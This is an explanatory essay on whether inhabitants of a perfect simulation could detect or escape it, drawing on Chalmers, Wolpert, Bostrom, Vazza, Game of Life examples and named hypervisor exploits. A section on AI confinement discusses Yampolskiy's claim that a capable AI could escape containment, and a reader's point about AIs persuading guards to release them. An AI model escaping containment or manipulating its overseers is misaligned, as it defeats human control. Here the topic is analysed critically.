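Chalmers is broadly sympathetic to the argument but adds other ways to avoid its conclusion, for example that simulated people might not be conscious. Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, objects that the argument undermines itself, because it relies on what people have learned about brains and computers, and its conclusion gives them a reason to distrust what they have learned. This dispute is about how likely simulations are, not about what a simulated person could discover, which depends on the kind of simulation.

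### What "perfect" means

In Nautilus' *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, an excerpt from the book *Reality+*, Chalmers distinguishes perfect simulations, which faithfully reproduce all the laws of physics, from imperfect ones, which allow approximations and exceptions. According to *Simulation Quantization* (2014), the physicist David Deutsch called a simulation perfect if its inputs and outputs match those of the physical system, while the physicist Richard Feynman wanted an exact simulation, in which the computer does exactly what nature does.

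All three definitions compare a simulation with an original, but isolation requires only that the host follow the simulation's own rules without error and give it no other input after the starting state. A weather simulation that rounds every number to ten digits is imperfect in Chalmers's sense, but it can still be perfect for the purpose of isolation, because the rounding is one of its rules. People inside might discover the rounding, but they could not tell whether a computer caused it or their world simply worked that way.

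The ban on other input excludes people who are plugged in from outside. The hero of *The Matrix* has a biological brain in the outer world, and after he takes the red pill his senses respond to that world. Chalmers calls such people biosims, and he calls a simulation that includes them impure. In a closed simulation, everyone's brain is part of the simulated world, so nobody can be unplugged from it.

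### The argument from rules and a starting state

Let *s*(*t*) be the complete state of the simulated world at step *t*, and let *f* be the rule that turns each state into the next:

*s*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*s*(*t*)).

Applying *f* to *s*(0) once gives *s*(1), applying it twice gives *s*(2), and so on. The rule and the starting state therefore determine the whole history.

Suppose two hosts, a modern server and a person with pencil and paper, correctly apply the same rule *f* from the same starting state. If their states match at step *t*, they also match at step *t* + 1. Since their states match at the start, by induction they match at every step.

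Any experiment inside the simulation is part of this history, because the instrument, the reading and the scientist's memory of it all belong to *s*(*t*). Every experiment therefore has the same result on both hosts, so none can reveal which host is running the simulation. This is close to Gueron and Seifert's argument that an idealized hypervisor cannot be detected, but it needs no exception for timing, because every clock inside the simulation is part of the state. In the terms of the 1970s and 1980s, the simulation has a complete virtual time, and the host does not interfere with it.

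The same holds if one host stops at step 1,000 while the other continues. The two histories are identical up to that step, so no one inside can tell from them that the end is near. The stopped simulation has no later state in which anyone could notice that it ended.

*A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability* (2022) reaches a similar view through the theory of computation. It argues that an artificial intelligence inside a simulation cannot compute certain facts about how the simulation runs, and conjectures that no algorithm can determine whether our universe is a simulation. The obstacle in a perfect simulation is simpler, because an investigator would have the same evidence whether or not the universe was simulated, and more computing power would not help.

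The argument assumes that a computer can calculate *f*. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) denies this for our universe. It contends that a complete theory of physics must include truths that no algorithm can reach, and concludes that our universe "is definitely not a simulation". *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that undecidable statements limit what anyone can prove about a system, which is different from what the system can do. To rule out simulation, someone would have to show that some physical process requires solving an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next, and nobody has found such a process.

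The reply seems right, as Conway's Game of Life shows. No algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether some other pattern will eventually appear, but the next step can be worked out by counting the live cells among each cell's eight neighbors.

### A pause in the Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway devised the game in 1970. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either live or dead, and every cell has eight neighbours. A live cell survives to the next generation if two or three of its neighbours are live. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live. All other cells are dead in the next generation.

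In a row of three live cells with nothing nearby, the two end cells have only one live neighbour each, so they die. The middle cell has two and survives. The cells just above and below it have three each, so they become live. The row has turned into a column, and in the next generation it turns back. This pattern, called a blinker, works as a very simple clock.

Suppose the host calculates ten generations a second but stops for an hour between generations 100 and 101. The blinker began as a row, so it is a row at generation 100 and a column at generation 101, as it would have been without the pause. The rest of the grid is also the same as it would have been, because each cell's state at generation 101 depends only on its own and its neighbours' states at generation 100, which the pause doesn't change.

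A better clock would not help a pattern inside the Game of Life detect that the game had been paused for an hour. *A Clock Created with Conway's Life* (Hackaday, 2017) describes a working digital clock built inside the game. *Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic* (Brown, Karpovich and colleagues, 2023) completed the proof that the game has repeating patterns of every length, so a clock could tick every seven generations or every million. But all these clocks count generations, and none pass during a pause. A person watching the screen would see the digital clock fall an hour behind, but a pattern inside would have nothing to compare it with.

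The host could reveal the pause by writing the outside time into a row of cells at each generation. Patterns could then read the time, which would jump by an hour between generations 100 and 101. The outside time would be an extra input, like the network clocks that could have exposed Blue Pill, so the simulation would no longer be perfect.

The host can also calculate the cells in any order, or all at once. In *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), the physicist Max Tegmark points out that how fast time seems to pass for a simulated observer does not depend on the computer's speed. He also suggests that a computer could store a world's whole history at once, instead of calculating it moment by moment, and that the inhabitants would find it just as real.

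Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proves that a computer could in principle simulate the universe it is in, including itself, if a computer can calculate how that universe evolves and the universe can contain a computer with unlimited memory. The simulation must lag behind the universe, because a computer that finished describing a moment at that same moment would have to fit a description of the whole universe, including its own memory, into that memory, which is impossible. People who looked at their own simulation would therefore see themselves with a delay. The people in the simulation would see the same delay when they looked at theirs, and no experiment could tell either group which level it was on.

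### Random numbers and interventions

Many simulations use random numbers, and some have operators who interfere. Both can be written as extra inputs to the rule:

*s*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*s*(*t*), *r*(*t*), *u*(*t*)),

where *r*(*t*) is the random input at step *t* and *u*(*t*) is whatever the operator does.

Wolpert treats randomness as an extra tape of random digits that the computer can read but not change. If the host prepares the whole tape in advance, the tape can count as part of the starting state, and the original argument applies. If the host generates digits as it goes, the argument still works in a weaker form. As long as the digits are fair and independent, each possible history has the same probability on every host, so the results of experiments give no evidence about which host is running the simulation.

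A flawed generator, by contrast, could pass information about the host to people inside, even if they did not recognize it as such. Suppose it produces 50% ones when the host is cool and 51% when it is warm. In a million digits, chance alone would typically move the share of ones by about 0.05 percentage points, so people inside who could observe the digits would easily notice a one-point change. They would not know that heat had caused it and might take it for a law of nature.

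Operators can put in far more information than that. Under Wolpert's definition of simulation, they can overwrite the running program or stop it early. Chalmers imagines them turning the Sydney Harbour Bridge upside down in the air, or showing people the simulation's source code. Such evidence would probably convince him, but he does not regard it as proof, since powerful wizards in an ordinary world could stage the same events. A simulation stays closed only if *u*(*t*) is empty at every step. An event the designers scheduled before the start is part of the rules, so it does not count as an intervention.

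### Which causes of failure would remain

Each failure of a real virtual machine or sandbox depends on particular conditions. Some require direct execution, in which the guest's instructions run on the host's processor. Others require a shared clock whose readings change with the host's speed. The rest require an error, an outside input, or just someone watching from outside.

| Cause | Example | What it needs | In a perfect simulation |
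|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions that reveal the host | SIDT | Direct execution | Gone |
| Errors in the host's code | VENOM, Januscape | An error | Gone |
| Shared caches | Flush+Reload | A shared clock | Gone |
| Speculative execution | Spectre, VMScape | A shared clock, and usually direct execution | Gone |
| Physical disturbance of memory | Rowhammer | An error in the hardware | Gone |
| Time signals from outside | Network clocks | An outside input | Gone |
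| Effects on the host's workload | Lampson's example of system load | An observer outside | Remains |

Most of these causes disappear even in an imperfect simulation. An ordinary software interpreter with its own clock and no network connection prevents leaks through SIDT and cache timing, which Spectre also usually uses. The host's processor still mispredicts and leaves traces of discarded work in its caches, but this doesn't change *s*(*t*).

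Errors in code and flipped bits in memory are harder to remove. A perfect simulation has none only because the definition excludes them. If Rowhammer flipped a bit in the memory that holds *s*(*t*), the next state would no longer follow from the rules, and the simulation would be imperfect. Real hosts can make such errors rare, but whether they could ever eliminate them is a separate question.

A perfect simulation would still contain any mistakes in the rules themselves, like the one in Java's class loaders. A simulated person who found one might gain powers such as changing distant objects at will. But *f* takes a state of the simulated world and returns another state of that world, so no rule, however strange, can produce a file on the host's disk.

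A perfect simulation of a world like ours would also contain computers with all the flaws of real ones. A simulated attacker could use Spectre to read a simulated neighbour's memory, because the caches and clocks of those computers would be part of *s*(*t*). The attacker could also escape from a simulated virtual machine, but only into the simulated computer running it.

### Learning about the host

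If the inhabitants of a simulation cannot distinguish one host from another by any experiment, they cannot discover the host's speed, design, location or owner, or establish that there is no host. In Nautilus' *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers* (2022), Chalmers says that perfect simulations are "almost by definition" indistinguishable from the worlds they simulate, so any evidence against being in one could be simulated.

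Observers inside a perfect simulation could read a message that its designers left in the starting state, but they could never check whether it was true. Suppose the first generation of a Game of Life spells out the host's serial number in live cells. If someone copied that starting state to a second host, the cells would spell out the same number, which would now be false.

The inhabitants can work out a few things about any possible host, such as that it must have enough memory to hold their world's state and be able to carry out the rules. Chalmers makes the similar point in the *Online Appendices for Reality+* that if a world can support simulations, so can any world that simulates it. These conclusions follow from logic alone and apply to every possible host, so they do not help to identify the actual one.

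Going further requires assuming that the host's world resembles one's own. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, argues from known physics that it is nearly impossible for our universe to be a simulation. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* accepts the calculation but replies that it concerns a universe like ours simulating a similar one. Chalmers expects a simulated world to be simpler than the one that contains it. For example, a universe with a trillion bits of complexity might simulate one with a billion. Someone in the smaller universe who measured its resources would learn very little about the larger one.

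People can still have reasons for a belief that no experiment can test. Schwarz gives the simulation hypothesis a low probability from the start, on the principle that we should not add layers of reality without need. Chalmers, in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, argues that we cannot rule the hypothesis out. These positions are compatible because a hypothesis can be very improbable and still impossible to rule out.

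### Being read by the host

The host has to store *s*(*t*) to calculate the next state, and whoever runs the host can copy *s*(*t*) at any step without changing anything in the simulation. Malware in a real virtual machine can sometimes notice such an inspection, but nobody in a perfect simulation could, however long the inspection took.

Encryption inside the simulation would not protect anyone from the host. If a simulated person encrypts a letter, the host's memory also holds the key, the original text and the state of the brain that composed it. Confidential computing would not help either, because the inhabitants' processor is part of the state that the host can read.

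Wolpert describes how the host's owners could lose the ability to read a simulation. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so the owners could run a whole encrypted world. If they then lost the key, the simulation would continue correctly, but it would look like random noise to them unless they used an enormous amount of computation to break the encryption. The inhabitants could not arrange this protection for themselves or find out whether they had it.

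Having the data is also different from understanding it. An operator with a complete record of every particle in a simulated city would still need to work out which particles made up a person and what that person was thinking. That takes effort, but the inhabitants can do nothing to stop the operator from doing it.

### Affecting the host

A simulated world always has some influence on its host, because it determines what the host has to calculate. In Wolpert's definition, the time the host needs depends on both the simulated world's starting state and how far ahead the host is calculating.

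Suppose a program for the Game of Life takes ten microseconds to update each live cell and skips empty parts of the grid. A pattern called the glider gun begins with a few dozen live cells and sends out a glider, a small moving pattern of five cells, every 30 generations. After 30,000 generations, there are about 1,000 gliders with 5,000 live cells between them. Each generation now takes the host about 50 milliseconds, up from less than half a millisecond at the start. The host has also used more electricity and given off more heat.

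A pattern that alternated between many live cells and few would vary the host's load, much as Lampson's borrowed program did in 1973, and somebody timing the host from outside could read the variation as a message. The pattern would be in a much weaker position than the borrowed program, whose author knew the computer and had arranged for someone to listen. A different program for the Game of Life might check every cell on the grid, live or dead, and take the same time for each generation. The history inside would be identical under either program, so a pattern could never tell whether its activity affected the host or whether anyone had noticed.

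Changing a computer's temperature or workload is not an escape, because it gives the pattern no control over what it reads or changes. The simulation can have much larger effects through the people who watch it. If simulated engineers design a better engine, an operator can build it. If they write a program, an operator can copy it out and run it on the host, where the simulation's rules no longer confine it. The simulation would still be perfect, because nothing had entered it.

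A simulation's results are what Lampson called a legitimate channel, like the borrowed program's bill. The operators could close this channel by never looking at the results, but then they would have little reason to run the simulation.

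## Whether an actual simulation would be perfect

A perfect simulation is free of errors by definition, but an actual simulation would be a program running on a machine, and either could go wrong. In *Hacking the Simulation* (2022), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argues that if our world is a simulation, people might be able to break out of it. A journal later published the paper as *How to Escape From the Simulation*.

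### Yampolskiy's argument from faulty software

The paper spends more space on ideas for escaping than on why escape should be possible. Its main argument is an induction from existing software, with roughly these steps:

1. Most known software has bugs.
2. If our world is a simulation, it is software.
3. So it probably has bugs too.
4. People can often exploit a bug to do things the designers never intended.
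5. So people in a simulated world could probably exploit one.

Yampolskiy accepts that the chance of finding a way out may be low, and that some simulations may be impossible to escape.

The paper's best example is a video game. In 2016, a player known as SethBling used only the controllers to write a small new game into the memory of an unmodified copy of Super Mario World, in under an hour. A flaw let the console run new code, which SethBling entered through Mario's exact movements. Yampolskiy infers that a sufficiently intelligent Mario could have done this from inside the game, if Mario's own actions wrote to the same memory.

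The example shows that events inside a flawed simulation can change the program that runs it. But players planned those events outside the game, where they could study the console and start again after a mistake. Many such sequences of moves fail if Mario is one pixel out of place. Yampolskiy also cites counterevidence from researchers who studied an Atari games console with ordinary scientific methods and learned very little about how it worked.

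### AI confinement

Yampolskiy's main argument starts from research suggesting that nobody can keep an AI confined in the long term. If so, he concludes, a very capable AI should also be able to get out of a simulated world, and could help people escape. By the same reasoning, if escape is impossible, confining an AI must be possible, at least in theory. But people might be unable either to escape or to confine an AI. Yampolskiy admits that simulators much cleverer than people might contain anything people build, including an AI that people could not contain.

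One reader objected on an online forum that the evidence about AI comes from the wrong kind of container. People confine an AI to get useful work out of it, so they deliberately let information through. The reader added that nobody had considered a container with no input or feedback from outside. Lampson's rule of total isolation came close in 1973, but the objection is a good one, because we can learn little about a world without a guard from an AI that persuades its guard to let it out.

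### Finding flaws from the inside

The weakest part of the induction is the step from a simulation having a bug to its inhabitants exploiting it. People who break hypervisors usually work with the source code, a manual or a copy of their own to practise on. Yibelo's team, for example, had its own machines set up to match Vercel's. The inhabitants of a simulation might have none of these, and would not know what kind of processor their code had to run on.

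People inside a simulation also could not learn from crashes. Ormandy fed hypervisors random input and watched for failures, but if an experiment inside a simulation crashes the host, the experimenters stop too. If the operator restarts a deterministic simulation from a saved state, the same people will repeat the experiment and crash the host again. The operator has to change something to get past that point, and the obvious change is to fix the bug. Nobody inside would remember the crash or know about the repair.

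Yampolskiy also notes that publishing his paper may already have led to a restart of the simulation with better security. This makes the argument hard to test, because we would expect attempts to escape to fail whether or not the world is a simulation. He lists several things that have had no visible effect, including running the Large Hadron Collider and using huge amounts of computing power to mine bitcoin.

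Some people propose overloading the host so that it skips its usual checks. A game console might skip checks to keep up with its player, but a simulation that nobody is waiting for can run more slowly instead.

Almost all the escape stories Yampolskiy found involve help from outside. In one, which Hans Moravec published in 1988, intelligent patterns in the Game of Life notice that cells occasionally break the rules. An overheating computer with dirty fan filters is causing the errors. The patterns use them to work out part of the computer's design and spell out a message on its screen, and the programmer lets them out. The simulation is imperfect because the errors are an outside input that gives the patterns information about the computer, but they still need someone to read their message.

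### Which bugs a simulator could avoid

Most known software may also be a poor guide to a simulator's software. Many flaws in hypervisors and processors come from efforts to save time, share hardware between customers or support old programs. A simulator running one world, with no customers and no old software, might not need to do any of these things. It could still contain ordinary oversights like the one behind VENOM.

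Size matters too. If errors occur independently at an average rate of *r* per line, a program of *L* lines has no errors with probability

*e*^(−*rL*).

At one error per 10,000 lines, a program of 1,000 lines has about a 90% chance of having no errors, while a program of a million lines would have about 100. The rules of the Game of Life fit in a few lines, but nobody knows how long a program for our physics would be. Many of its bugs would also be useless for escaping. For example, a mistake in calculating friction would just change how friction works.

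### Shortcuts and repairs

A simulator might accept more errors to save computation. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) expects simulators to include only enough detail to make the world seem real to the people in it. The host could leave out the inside of a rock until somebody broke it open, much as some games create scenery only where the player goes. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) also argues that a realistic simulation of a civilization's ancestors would have to be an efficient approximation.

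These shortcuts would make the program more complicated. A program that updates every particle by the same rule doesn't need to distinguish people from anything else, but one that fills in details on demand has to track who is looking at what, store what it has already shown them, and make everyone's observations agree. KVM's shadow page tables needed similar bookkeeping, and a missing check there led to Januscape. Shortcuts therefore make Yampolskiy's premise about bugs more plausible.

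Repairs could make those bugs harder to exploit. Bostrom suggests that operators could edit the brain of anyone who noticed a mistake, or rerun the simulation from a save point. Such a simulation would not be perfect, but its inhabitants might learn no more than those of a perfect one, because each repair removes the evidence. The main weakness is that operators can repair only the mistakes they notice.

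### Looking for a grid in cosmic rays

Some physicists have looked for signs of particular shortcuts. Physicists already simulate small regions of space as a lattice, or grid of points, to study the strong nuclear force. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) asked what people would observe if our universe were an early simulation of this kind, on a cubic grid.

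A grid has preferred directions. For a simple wave on a cubic grid with spacing *b*, in units where energy equals momentum in smooth space, the energy is

*E* = (2/*b*) √(sin²(*p*₁*b*/2) + sin²(*p*₂*b*/2) + sin²(*p*₃*b*/2)),

where *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the parts of its momentum *p* along the three axes. If *pb* is 1, a wave moving along an axis has 95.9% of its smooth-space energy, and one moving along the cube's diagonal has 98.6%. If *pb* is 0.01, the two differ by only about three parts in a million. Only very energetic particles could therefore reveal a fine grid.

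Cosmic rays are the most energetic particles anyone has detected. Cosmic-ray protons above about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts should lose energy by colliding with the microwave radiation that fills space. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) explains that if space were simulated on a grid, this cutoff would vary with the direction the protons came from.

Beane and colleagues calculated from the cutoff in the observed energies that the points of any such grid must be less than about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ metres apart. Nearly a trillion steps of that length would fit across a proton. The calculation limits the spacing of a grid but doesn't show that one exists. Bostrom thinks the test is unlikely to detect a simulation run by advanced simulators, since human physicists already use better methods that remove such traces. Even if astronomers found the pattern, it might mean only that space is a grid. A grid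 in the simulation's rules also wouldn't give its inhabitants a way out.

### Testing for results computed on demand

In *On testing the simulation theory* (2017), Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues assume that the host has limited computing resources, so it might save work by calculating a result only when somebody observes it. They propose tests based on experiments in which particles behave like waves.

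Particles sent one at a time through two slits gradually build up a striped pattern on a screen. The stripes disappear if a detector records which slit each particle used, and quantum theory predicts that they disappear whether or not anyone reads the record. If the host calculated results only for observers, destroying the record before anyone saw it might bring the stripes back.

The paper proposes experiments but reports no results. If the stripes did not return, that would be evidence against a host that calculates the result only when an observer looks, but not against one that calculates it when the detector responds. If the stripes did return, physicists would have to revise quantum theory, though a simulation would not be the only possible explanation.

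Bostrom adds that simulators could fake the results of any test. Following an argument by the philosopher Preston Greene, he also says it may be wiser not to run a test that would settle the matter. If the simulators want to learn how real civilizations develop, a simulation whose inhabitants discover they are in one is less useful to them, and they may shut it down.

### The energy needed to simulate the Earth

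Vazza argues that physics rules out a detailed simulation altogether. The calculation starts with the most information that a region of space can hold. It then applies the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at temperature *T*,

*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the microwave radiation in space, this is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules.

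| Simulation | Smallest detail (metres) | Bits | Energy to store them (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| Earth, full detail | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 3 × 10⁵² |
| Earth, low resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ | 4 × 10²⁸ |

The visible universe contains about 3 × 10⁷¹ joules, far too little to simulate another like it. Simulating Earth in full detail would take as much energy as the mass of a large star cluster contains. A low-resolution Earth would need only the energy the Sun gives off in two minutes. The most energetic neutrinos that pass through the planet set this resolution, because a coarser simulation would not match what detectors have recorded.

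Running the low-resolution Earth is much harder than storing it. Light crosses the smallest detail in 4.1 × 10⁻³² seconds, so each simulated second takes about 2.4 × 10³¹ steps. The fastest computer Vazza considers is a tiny black hole, which could perform at most 5.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per bit per second. At one operation per bit per step, a simulated second would take

(2.4 × 10³¹) / (5.6 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 4.3 × 10¹³ seconds,

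or about 1.4 million years. (The paper gives 14 million, apparently a slip in converting from seconds.) With steps of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, about the shortest time anyone has measured directly, it would take between 40 and 10,000 seconds.

Slowness alone does not rule out a simulation, because nobody inside would notice it. Energy is a more serious obstacle. If each of the shorter steps used as much energy as storing the data, a simulated second would take about 10⁶⁰ joules, the energy in the mass of nearly six trillion Suns. Vazza notes that a computer can in principle avoid some of this energy use by never erasing data, though not when it corrects errors.

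### Whether the host needs all that detail

The estimate depends on what the host has to calculate. The low-resolution Earth needs about 4 × 10⁸² operations per simulated second. Gwern, in *Simulation Inferences*, cites Bostrom's rough figure of 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations for simulating a world. Bostrom's figure is so much lower because he counts only the operations needed to give people convincing experiences.

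Vazza replies that a simulation in which many people share one consistent world and do experiments in it would soon need a detailed model of the planet. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* objects that Vazza asserts this without showing it. The objection is fair for neutrinos, since a host could produce a believable flash in a detector without simulating the particle's path through the Earth.

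Other observations are harder to fake. Suppose a simulated computer finds the two prime factors of a 600-digit number. Anyone can multiply them to check the answer, so the host must either compute the factors or already have them. Bostrom's original paper made an exception for cases like this, in which people use unseen processes to get results they can check.

A similar dispute followed a 2017 paper by Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin about quantum systems that ordinary computers cannot simulate efficiently. Fully describing *n* two-state particles can require 2ⁿ numbers, so 300 particles can require about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Some news reports treated the paper as proof that we do not live in a simulation. In *Because you asked*, Aaronson replied that nobody had falsified the simulation hypothesis and that it remains unfalsifiable. Bostrom points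 out that simulators could use quantum computers.

All these estimates also assume that the host obeys our physics. To see what happens without that assumption, Vazza generated a million imaginary universes in which six physical constants varied over 20 powers of ten. Some could run the low-resolution Earth in real time on roughly the power of a nuclear reactor, scaled to each universe. Their constants differed enormously from ours, and Vazza does not claim that life could exist there. Vazza accepts that no test is possible if the host has entirely different laws, and suggests that creatures in the game Pac-Man would measure energy in power pellets and never guess that gravity exists.

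### The argument from undecidability

*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, by Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss and two colleagues, treats a complete theory of physics as a finite list of axioms with rules for deriving results. If the axioms are consistent and can express arithmetic, then by Gödel's theorem some true statements cannot be derived from them. Related theorems show that the system cannot define truth for its own statements or settle statements above a certain complexity. The paper concludes that nature must contain something non-algorithmic that makes these statements true, and that no computer could reproduce it.

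The conclusion does not follow, because limits on proof do not limit what a computer can run, as *Provability vs. Execution* points out. Faizal and colleagues cite real undecidable problems in physics, such as whether a quantum system has a gap between its lowest energy and the next, which no algorithm can determine for every system. But that result concerns infinitely large systems, and a host only needs to calculate the next state of the system it is simulating. Wolpert notes that similar results concern properties nobody can measure.

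*Can we debug the Universe?* (2009) makes the more limited claim that we should not expect any program to simulate the whole universe if nature includes processes that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot compute. This is reasonable for computers like ours, but the host's world might also contain such processes, and its computers might use them.

### Wolpert's analysis and hardware errors

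Wolpert proves that one universe can simulate a different one under much the same conditions as for simulating itself. The simulated universe must be computable and the host universe must be able to contain a powerful enough computer, but their physics can differ. The proof does not cover whether anyone would have the resources to do it.

Wolpert also uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it calculates what it should. Simulators therefore could not have a tool that checks every possible simulation for errors, but they could still prove a particular program correct, as the seL4 team did for its kernel.

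The computers in Wolpert's proof never make mistakes, but real hardware does. One remedy is to run several copies and accept the majority's answer. If each copy independently gets an operation wrong with a small probability *p*, the chance that a majority of three are wrong is about

3*p*².

For an error rate of one in a million, this is three in a trillion, which is still far too high for a host that performs 4 × 10⁸² operations per simulated second. With 35 copies, the chance falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁹⁹, or roughly one error every 170 million years of simulated time. More copies would make errors even rarer and use more energy. But an overheating machine like the one in Moravec's story might damage many copies at once, and a mistake in the program would be in every copy.
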